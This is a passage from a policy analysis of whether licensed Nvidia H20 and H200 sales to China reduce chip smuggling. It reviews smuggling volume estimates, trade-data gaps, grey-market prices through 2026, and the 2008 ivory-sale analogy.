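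Orders probably overstate demand, though. A customer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and it risks little if it can cancel. If a company's purchases are limited by its budget, licensed chips will displace some smuggled ones, because the $216,000 it spends on eight licensed H200s can't also be spent on smuggled chips. If the company has money to spare and can't find enough chips, it will probably buy both.

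In 2026 the second situation seems to have been more common among the large internet companies, which had ordered far more H200s than had reached the mainland. Sales may still displace smuggling, but at their present scale they could displace only a small part of it. A much larger supply might displace more, though it would also give China much more computing power.

### Who makes the argument

The argument comes mainly from researchers and journalists, usually as a forecast or an assumption. IFP assumes in its projections that China would not need to smuggle Blackwell chips if it could buy them legally. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote CNAS's 2025 report on chip smuggling, expected smuggling to shrink once Chinese companies could buy H200s.

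Reuters reached a similar view after reviewing more than 100 tenders and academic papers and finding that Chinese buyers were already getting H200s on the grey market. Its report, which NDTV published as *Explained*, described customers who "will jump at the chance for legal bulk buys". But the expected buyers included China's defence industry, which the BIS rule bars from receiving licensed chips.

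American officials have defended the sales for reasons other than reducing smuggling. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in July 2025 that selling the H20 would "deprive Huawei" of business (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). He supported H200 sales that December for the same reason, although within days he complained that China was rejecting the chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also identifies limiting Huawei's market as the administration's aim. Lutnick's reasons for the H20 decision did not include smuggling either.

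Sacks had played down smuggling. A month before the H20 decision, he mocked the idea that someone could carry AI chips "in the back of a briefcase", according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Dismisses AI Chip Smuggling Fears*. AI servers are large and heavy, but smugglers can ship them as ordinary freight. If he thought smuggling was rare, he had little reason to promote legal sales as a way to reduce it.

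Nvidia does not seem to have argued that legal sales would reduce smuggling. Lee and Li report that Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said there was no concrete evidence that buyers were reselling chips. The company's public case was that export controls had failed to stop China's progress and had damaged American economic and technological leadership (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*). The newsletter Culpium opposed the H200 sales, but its *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* tried to build the strongest case for them from Huang's statements. It found three benefits, none of which was reduced smuggling: less revenue for Chinese chipmakers, Chinese dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software, and more money for American companies. Nvidia did say that smuggled chips were inefficient, which would fit the argument, but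 it said so in response to reports of smuggling and not to justify sales.

The argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours the sales, also relies on competition with Chinese chipmakers.

Which chips the United States should license depends on whether the aim is to win customers from Huawei or from smugglers. A licensed chip only has to beat Huawei's products to win Huawei's customers. Rhodium Group expects this reasoning to lead to a "sliding scale", on which the United States permits better chips as Chinese ones improve. But a licensed H200 bought instead of a Huawei chip does not replace a smuggled one. To win customers from smugglers, a licensed chip has to compete with the smuggled B200. As long as Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, a policy designed around Huawei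 will leave smugglers with the customers who want the best chips.

### The ivory sale of 2008

The argument so far is based on the assumption that legal sales do not change smugglers' costs or create new demand for smuggled goods. Economists have tested this assumption on elephant ivory. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned the international ivory trade in 1989. In 2008 its members let four southern African countries hold a one-time sale of stockpiled ivory, and China bought 62 tons and Japan 45. Supporters hoped the legal supply would take customers from poachers.

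Hsiang and Sekar used records from 77 sites in Africa and Asia, where field staff noted how many of the dead elephants they found had been killed illegally. The average share was 34 per cent from 2003 to 2007 and 50 per cent from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that the share jumped suddenly by 13 percentage points in 2008, the year of the announcement. Allowing for natural deaths, this implies about 66 per cent more poaching.

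They suggest two ways in which a legal market could have this effect:

- **Cover for illegal goods.** Legal ivory makes illegal ivory harder to recognise, which reduces the cost of selling it. In China, larger legal carvings came with a photo identity card. Dealers sold the carvings, kept the cards, and used them to pass off smuggled pieces as legal.
- **New demand.** Once some ivory is legal, buying it carries less stigma, and customers may not know which pieces are legal. People who had stayed out of the market may enter it, and the legal supply may be too small for them.

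Either effect can outweigh displacement, so economic theory alone cannot predict whether a legal sale reduces smuggling.

CITES's technical advisers disputed the result in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They objected that poaching had been rising since 2006, before the sale. They also argued that the jump would have disappeared if Hsiang and Sekar had given more weight to sites with more carcasses, as they should have. Other events of 2008, such as the financial crisis, might also have affected poaching.

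*To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, by Do, Levchenko and Ma, found the jump only at sites with few carcasses. At a site with three carcasses, changing the recorded cause of one death can double the share of illegal killings. Reclassifying seven carcasses at the smallest sites made the jump statistically insignificant. The paper also examined 4,873 raw ivory prices and found no marked change in 2008 in either Africa or China.

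Hsiang and Sekar found almost the same estimated jump when they weighted the sites by carcass numbers in a later version of the study. In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), they answered that sales of gold, diamonds and jewellery in China showed no similar jump, and that they had never called the sale the only cause. They can also explain steady prices in China, because extra demand raises the price while easier smuggling lowers it. Steady prices in Africa are harder to explain, because poachers would normally need a higher price to kill more elephants, unless many more of them were willing to do it at the old price.

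The evidence is too contested to establish that the sale increased poaching, but the critics did not find the decline the sale's supporters had hoped for either. Do and colleagues concluded that poaching kept rising along its existing trend. The CITES advisers recorded a brief dip in 2009, which Hsiang and Sekar attribute mainly to a drought in Kenya that killed many elephants and so lowered the share of deaths caused by poachers.

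The comparison with ivory is limited because companies buy chips to do work, so stigma probably matters little, and because H200 sales can continue for years. But as with ivory, legal sales can make smuggled goods harder to identify. Before the licences, an H200 in mainland China was evidence of smuggling. Now an investigator has to find out whether that particular chip had a licence. Smuggled B200s are no harder to identify than before, because the United States has not licensed any for China.

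Licensed sales could also increase demand for smuggled chips, because both run the same software. A company that builds its systems around CUDA on licensed H200s can add smuggled B200s with little extra work, whereas one that has moved to Huawei would have to adapt its software. If the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's technology, as Lutnick and Huang hoped, those developers will also remain potential customers for smuggled Nvidia chips. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would take longer to appear than any immediate displacement of smuggled chips by licensed ones.

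The ivory model also implies that grey-market prices are limited evidence of how much smuggling is happening. A fall in price may mean that smugglers have lost customers, or that smuggling has become easier, in which case more chips could be arriving. A rise in price points to higher demand and more smuggling in the model, but even that is uncertain for chips, because tighter customs checks in China can raise the price of a smuggled H200 while fewer get through.

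## How much smuggling is there, and how is it estimated?

Researchers estimate the volume of chip smuggling from court cases, news reports and trade records, because grey-market prices do not show how many smuggled chips reach China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, which would mean that smugglers supplied about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Epoch puts a 90 per cent probability on a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. If the total is near the bottom of that range, prosecutors and journalists have already found most of the smuggling. A total near the top would mean that China has obtained more computing power from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

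These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, puts that remote computing power at about one million H100e, more than the median of any estimate of smuggled chips.

Epoch built two models, one to estimate how many chips leave lawful trade and the other to estimate how many smuggled chips vendors sell inside China. Every smuggled chip passes through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree.

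### Counting alleged diversions

For the diversion model, Epoch listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They range from a college student's six A100s to the alleged schemes at Supermicro and Megaspeed, which together account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power.

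Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors allege that people at the company sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the front company as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Running that many servers would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. In the indictment, prosecutors trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of what the front company ordered went there. Epoch therefore counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers as smuggled.

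The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them when it audited the company's sites. Epoch assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China.

Later evidence on Megaspeed is mixed. Nvidia said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but according to Grunewald it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. Megaspeed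 denies smuggling.

### How much depends on the detection rate

Epoch turns its list of cases into an estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the resulting totals. A simpler calculation with single values shows how it works:

1. Discount the doubtful cases. The midpoints of Epoch's ranges give about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. The ten other cases add about 30,000, for a total of roughly 191,000.
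2. Allow for false or exaggerated reports. Epoch's median assumption is that 80 per cent of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate, which leaves 153,000.
3. Divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 per cent | 612,000 |
| 80 per cent | 191,000 |

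Epoch's simulation gives a similar result, with a median of about 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces nearly that whole interval. The dispute over Megaspeed affects the estimate much less. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the total would be 434,000 if none of the missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips. Epoch chose a median of about 25 per cent, partly because studies of other offences suggest that authorities detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It argues that detection is easier than interception because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can trace earlier shipments. That is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it does little to narrow Epoch's range, which is 10 to 80 per cent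 in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

Applying the same detection rate to every case may also overstate the total. A scheme worth billions of dollars is probably easier to notice than an order for a few hundred chips, and the two largest cases dominate Epoch's list. If investigators and reporters had found half of the large-scale smuggling and a quarter of the rest, the calculation would give about 354,000 H100e.

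### Counting vendors in China

Epoch's resale model multiplies the number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. For that year Epoch uses CNAS's range of 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025, when fewer reporters counted vendors, it widens the range to 20 to 200.

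Sales per vendor are harder to estimate. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described one order for 2,000. Epoch generally uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor. It then raises the total to account for buyers who organise their own smuggling. Its median assumption is that vendors and brokers handle 82 per cent of the trade.

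For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each in 2024 would have sold 120,000 in total, and dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000. But 38 vendors selling 204 chips each would have sold fewer than 8,000, and 150 vendors selling 12,000 each would have sold 1.8 million. Epoch's simulation makes such extremes unlikely by varying each vendor's sales separately, although good and bad years still affect all vendors together.

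A few very large vendors can still change the total substantially. The Financial Times reported that one of them, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months in 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20 to China. The newspaper put total grey-market sales in those months at more than $1 billion, which Epoch converts to the equivalent of about 44,000 H100s.

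The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averages the two models' simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion model, which relies on specific cases. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher of the two results because both models occasionally produce very large totals, and averaging one of these with a typical total from the other model still gives a large number.

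Averaging also narrows the range, because an unusually high result from one model is usually averaged with an ordinary result from the other. This is justified only if the models' errors are independent. But five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch's evidence on resale, and some of the Supermicro servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the indictment. The range should therefore probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

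### Why the published estimates differ

CNAS made the main earlier estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk made one for 2025. Epoch converted them into the same units for comparison with its own:

| Year | Source | Chips, median | H100e, median | H100e, 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
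| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch assumes about 83 per cent were H100s or H200s, while CNAS's figures imply about 67 per cent, with older A100s making up the rest. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's computing power. For 2025, Epoch assumes about half the chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk does. As a result, Epoch's 2025 estimate is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54 per cent higher in computing power.

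CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, front companies buy small batches of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and send some of them on to China. The allegations against Megaspeed describe the second route.

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took CNAS's 2024 figure as its starting point for 2025, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's ranges for vendors and their sales. All three also draw on a small number of newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro allegations became public, and those allegations make up half of Epoch's list of diversions. If they are exaggerated, both estimates are too high.

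CNAS also found 132 online listings, which together implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

ChinaTalk also checked its result by estimating China's computing power in two ways, by adding up the supply of chips and by calculating what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100e, including chips used remotely. Their agreement is weak evidence about the amount of smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only 452,000 H100e of the supply total. Halving that figure would lower the total by 8 per cent, far less than the margin of error.

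The smuggled share of China's computing power also depends on what else is in the total. Counting only chips inside China, ChinaTalk estimates 904,000 H100e of domestic chips, 460,000 of legal imports and 452,000 of smuggled chips. Smuggled chips are therefore a quarter of its total, compared with a third of Epoch's.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs statistics provide a check that does not depend on newspapers or prosecutors. In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch's April estimate, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz treats the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling.

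Smuggling could produce such a gap because smugglers have more reason to hide chips when they leave Malaysia than when they enter China. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", as The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports. If the servers had gone through, Malaysia's export records would have missed them, but an importer in China would have had less reason to lie about them.

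At the prices in Epoch's figures for Supermicro, $3.2 billion would buy servers with about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch's median for all routes. The comparison is rough because the gap may include servers without AI chips.

Lawful trade can also create a gap between export and import records. China records the country where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent them. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and ships it through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. The $3.2 billion gap is therefore evidence that smuggling is large, but it doesn't prove that smugglers moved that amount.

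Records of individual shipments capture much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals are close to a minimum.

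### Estimates that include 2026

No one has published an estimate for 2026 with a method as open as Epoch's. The nearest substitute is from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its 4 December report, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the value of restricted chips visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more for the year.

Nanos and colleagues started from a much larger mismatch than the Malaysian one. By value, China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Most of this gap need not be suspicious, because China counts Taiwanese servers as imports from Taiwan even when they arrive through another country, and the category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. They therefore looked at the average value per server in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade. It had jumped in 2026 to between $350,000 and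 $450,000, which is too high for ordinary servers but close to the price of a complete AI system.

At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. With eight B200s per server, that would be 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e. This is slightly more than Epoch's median for the whole of 2025, so smuggling through these routes may have grown. The average value is good evidence that AI servers were being shipped, but it does not show how many were restricted or lacked a licence. Licensed H200s could also add to the Taiwanese mismatch, since they come from Taiwan but reach China through the United States.

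Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China over the years. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and a B200 server about 14, so 1.5 gigawatts could power between 1.2 million and 1.9 million H100e, before allowing for cooling. That range is two to three times Epoch's median, although it covers a period that is longer by most of a year. The estimate is hard for others to check because only SemiAnalysis's subscribers can see the detailed data behind it.

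Another allegation could raise the totals. According to Grunewald, The Information reported that Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all twelve cases on Epoch's list combined. The Information's report relies on two people who know Huang. Megaspeed may have bought some of these chips, so adding the full number to Epoch's list could count those twice.

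### Detecting a change within a few months

Testing whether licensed sales reduce smuggling would require comparing the volume smuggled shortly before and after a policy change. Epoch publishes quarterly figures but did not measure each quarter separately. For 2024, it split its annual total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, which put 18 per cent in the first quarter and 33 per cent in the last. The estimated rise from about 29,000 to 52,000 H100e is a result of that assumption.

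The same problem affects Epoch's 2025 estimates. Epoch allowed for larger sales by vendors while the United States was blocking the H20, because of the reports about Gate of the Era. Its quarterly figures are therefore not independent evidence that the block increased smuggling.

Counts of known cases come too late to show how much smuggling is happening now. US prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges in March 2026, about ten months after the shipments that the indictment traced to China. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024 and that the government requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, a year and a half before the blacklisting. A recent quarter will always seem to have little smuggling because investigators have not finished examining it.

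Trade statistics appear sooner, but changes in them can have several explanations. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Smugglers may have been preparing to move the machines on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers were stocking up before a planned American rule took effect. Once Malaysia required export permits, smugglers also had a stronger reason to mislabel servers, which could have widened the gap between Malaysia's trade figures and China's even if smuggling did not increase.

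Seizures depend on how hard officials look, so a doubling could mean more smuggling or better inspections. Malaysia intercepted another shipment of servers, worth $12.2 million, in October 2026, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That shipment and the one seized in June were together worth roughly $25 million, about 0.2% of the $11 billion that Nanos and colleagues found in the year's trade data.

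Comparisons over a year or more are somewhat more reliable. Epoch's median estimate triples between 2024 and 2025, and an error in the detection rate wouldn't change that ratio if it affected both years equally. But journalists and investigators paid more attention to smuggling over this period, so part of the apparent growth could come from their finding a larger share of it in 2025.

Licensed sales have so far been too small for any effect on smuggling to show clearly in such estimates. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China. Even if each had replaced a smuggled H100, smuggling would have fallen by 40,000 H100e, about 8 per cent of Epoch's median for 2025. Epoch's interval for that year is more than 25 times as wide as that reduction.

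## Did smuggling fall when legal sales were allowed?

Grey-market demand for Nvidia chips seems to have dipped in July 2025, when the United States said it would allow H20 sales again. Nobody has shown that the dip lasted, or that legal sales reduced smuggling at any other time. Yearly smuggling estimates are too coarse to show whether they did, so most of the evidence is dealers' prices and reported sales around the times when legal supply opened or closed.

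If buyers treat legal chips as a substitute for smuggled ones, grey-market sales and prices should fall when legal supply opens and rise when it closes. Legal supply changed several times between 2024 and 2026, but other conditions always changed at the same time. New chips came out, police broke up smuggling networks, and Chinese customs officers sometimes stopped both legal and smuggled chips.

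### 2024: the H20 on legal sale

Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about one million H20 chips to Chinese companies in 2024, the chip's first year on sale, for more than $12 billion.

Smuggling grew over the same period. According to Epoch AI, a CNAS analysis from late 2023 suggested that the volume was still fairly low. Epoch AI's own median estimate for 2024 is 159,000 H100 equivalents. One million H20s have a combined arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100 equivalents, so by that measure smugglers supplied about as much computing power as Nvidia's legal H20 sales did.

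This is strong evidence that legal sales can't replace enforcement, at least when the legal chip is an H20. It is much weaker evidence on whether the H20 displaced some smuggling, because smuggling might have been even higher without it. Demand for AI computing was rising, and Nvidia was making more H100s, which gave smugglers more to divert.

The best legal chip had also become worse, because the October 2023 rule ended sales of the H800 and left companies that wanted to train large models with the much slower H20 just before smuggling took off. Epoch thinks the rule increased the incentive to smuggle. On this reading, 2024 fits the substitution argument quite well, since buyers turned to smugglers after the United States withdrew the legal chip they would have preferred.

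### April to July 2025: the H20 ban

If legal sales reduce smuggling, some of Nvidia's customers should have turned to smugglers when the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025. That July the Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the ban.

The newspaper based this figure on sales contracts, company filings and people directly involved in the deals, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). Reuters could not verify it. Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case have since alleged that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May alone, which makes the figure easier to believe.

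The $1 billion in sales during the ban does not show that smuggling increased, because the coverage gives no comparable figure for the months before April. Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Its modeled estimate for all smuggling in the last quarter of 2024, when the H20 was still on legal sale, is about 52,000 H100e. The first figure covers only the sales that reporters found and the second is a rough estimate of the total, so smuggling may well have risen, but $1 billion could also have been a normal amount for a quarter.

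If sales did rise, the B200 is an obvious alternative explanation. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* reports that several Chinese distributors began selling it in May 2025, a month after the H20 restriction. Epoch assumes that B200s made up 55 per cent of the chips sold in those months. The B200 was new and much faster than any chip Chinese companies could buy legally, so dealers would have found customers for it even if the H20 had still been available. The Supermicro indictment describes servers with B200s going to China from April. The earliest of those servers had probably been ordered before anyone in the trade knew of the H20 restriction.

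Dealers may also have rushed to move chips before smuggling routes closed. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Department was discussing new controls on exports to countries such as Thailand, possibly from September. Such a rush would raise sales for a few months and lower them afterwards.

On the other hand, the ban may have been too short to show its full effect. Many customers had bought H20s just before it began and still had new chips to install. A longer ban would have left more of them without enough chips.

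### July to December 2025: the ban lifted

The substitution argument predicts that legal sales will reduce demand for smuggled chips, and the only direct report of this effect comes from Epoch. In a note to its smuggling estimate, Epoch says that demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall in the summer of 2025, when the United States lifted the H20 restrictions. It gives no figures and says it is unclear whether grey-market sales rebounded when H20 sales failed to resume.

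Too few legal chips were sold to explain the fall in smuggling. Nvidia's $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October amounted to only about 4,300 chips. If buyers were responding to the policy, it was because they expected to get legal chips later. A company that thinks it can order H20s in a month or two may put off a deal with a smuggler. But it still needs the computing power, and if the H20s never come, it has to return to the smuggler, buy a Chinese chip or do without.

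In mid-September, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, and customs officers began a crackdown on Nvidia chips at Chinese ports. Tom's Hardware expected the inspections to hurt the grey market too, including the trade in repurposed A100 and H100 boards. Buyers therefore had more reason to look for smuggled chips while those chips became harder to bring in, so demand for them could have recovered fully even if sales did not.

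Prices might show which effect was stronger, but the available figures conflict. The markup on a smuggled B200 server in July 2025 was about 50 per cent. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), who interviewed four industry sources for Reuters, report that by late that year a server with eight B300s, the next version of the chip, cost about 4 million yuan (nearly $590,000) in China. They put the American price at around $500,000, which would mean a markup of less than 20 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) gives an American price of nearly $400,000, which would mean the markup was still close to 50 per cent.

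If the markup did shrink in late 2025, abundant supply explains it at least as well as weak demand. According to a Financial Times survey cited by Tom's Hardware, renting AI chips was once cheaper in China than in the United States because smuggled chips were so abundant.

### January 2026: H200s held at customs

Trump's approval of the H200 in December 2025 gave Chinese buyers a much better chip to wait for. When customs officers began holding H200s at the border in January, one would have expected the waiting companies to turn to smugglers, and some apparently considered it. The South China Morning Post found that resellers were receiving enquiries from buyers with urgent needs, according to Tom's Hardware.

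The evidence for a shift is thin. One reseller had received a couple of enquiries in two days, which may not have led to purchases. The $330,000 price of a smuggled eight-chip server was reportedly 50 per cent above Nvidia's official price in China. That implies an official price of about $220,000, which is close to the cost of eight licensed chips at $27,000 each, without the server. The premium for the same equipment may therefore have been much smaller.

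The market for smuggled H200s existed before the customs block. Reuters found them in a review of Chinese tenders and academic papers before China had decided whether to admit licensed ones. One professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory owned eight, according to the Reuters text on LexisNexis.

At the same time, the customs checks made both smuggled and licensed H200s scarce, which alone would have raised their price. American enforcement had also become more visible. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which the Justice Department broke up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The department announced this on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump approved H200 sales, as The Wire China (2026) also noted. Any change in the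 grey market after that date could be a response to either announcement.

The network itself was probably too small to affect the whole market. At $27,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 6,000 chips, or 2 per cent of Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2025. The network's exposure could still have frightened other smugglers or led them to charge more for the risk.

China eased the block on paper within a fortnight, conditionally clearing ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Yet the price of a smuggled B300 server rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million by the end of April, which suggests that promises of legal chips were not enough to hold down demand for smuggled ones.

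Pan and colleagues' sources connected this rise with three developments:

- **Enforcement.** Prices had been climbing since early in the year, but they rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. The sources linked the scarcity to the prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder in March.
- **Demand.** Three Chinese model developers reported that use of their models in February and March had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December, according to the bank Morgan Stanley.
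- **The missing H200s.** Uncertainty over H200 exports also pushed up the price of the B300.

The missing H200s are the only evidence for the substitution argument, but that evidence is worth taking seriously. Traders apparently saw buyers treat the H200 and the smuggled B300 as at least partial substitutes. Nobody has separated this effect from the others, and the timing of the sharpest increase suggests that enforcement was its main cause.

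By June, B300 servers cost more than 8 million yuan. Even servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, had risen from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. Tom's Hardware attributes the increases to both the smuggling crackdown and the Chinese customs block. After the Supermicro charges, Taiwan and Malaysia had opened their own investigations, which cut off routes smugglers relied on. Rising memory prices also contributed, but they cannot explain much of the B300's increase, because the same server's price in the United States had risen only about 10 per cent by April.

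### After the deliveries of August 2026

The most direct test would compare the grey market before and after the first sizeable deliveries of licensed H200s in August 2026. Companies that had not received any also had new reason to expect some. Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and Lenovo and other partners told customers in China that business could resume, according to Tom's Hardware.

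Published figures don't show whether smuggling fell. They include no sales volumes for the months before and after the deliveries, and no later prices for smuggled H200s. The closest substitute is the price of the B300, which rose sharply. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a price of $2.8 million on 9 November. By 26 November, dealers were asking as much as $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

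| Date | Reported price of a B300 server in China | Source | Legal supply at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($590,000) | Pan and colleagues | H20 kept out; H200 sales approved in December |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | Pan and colleagues | H200 licensed but not delivered |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Tom's Hardware | H200 still blocked |
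| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million (per "rack") | Downing | Small H200 deliveries since August |
| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Ferreira | Nvidia had stopped licensed sales |

The November figures are not perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, because a rack can hold more than one server and $3.4 million is the top of a range of asking prices. Still, Ferreira's markup implies an American price of about $570,000 to $680,000, which is consistent with a single eight-chip server. The price in China had therefore probably at least doubled since June, and may have tripled.

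The price rose, though one would expect it to have fallen if the August deliveries had relieved the shortage. The deliveries may still have displaced some smuggling, and the price might have risen slightly further without them. But the chips that reached the mainland could have replaced at most 8 per cent of a year's smuggling, and a company that wants a B300 may not accept an H200.

Other causes also had a much larger effect. American pressure had closed some routes through Southeast Asia, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026), which draws on Financial Times interviews with people in the trade. Smugglers responded by buying in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and shipping through Hong Kong. The old routes could carry complete training servers, while the European ones carry mostly individual chips that buyers have to build into systems in China.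 The traders described the new routes as smaller and less reliable.

Chinese companies were meanwhile losing access to chips abroad. Downing reports that Nvidia had told cloud partners outside China to keep at least 51 per cent of their business with non-Chinese customers, which gave Chinese companies another reason to bid for servers at home. The BIS rule on remote access also encouraged such bids, but BIS announced it on 16 November, a week after the $2.8 million price appeared, so it could have caused only the last part of the price increase unless traders had expected it.

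Prices outside China moved the other way. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule took effect, sellers offered thousands of B300s they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers. One of its sources runs GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware. Data centres in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American companies, and rental prices dipped. B300s were becoming easier to find in the rest of Asia while selling at record prices in China. The price gap most likely reflects the cost of getting a chip across the border, which depends much more on enforcement than on how many H200s the United States has licensed. The unwanted B300s could also become the smugglers' next source of supply.

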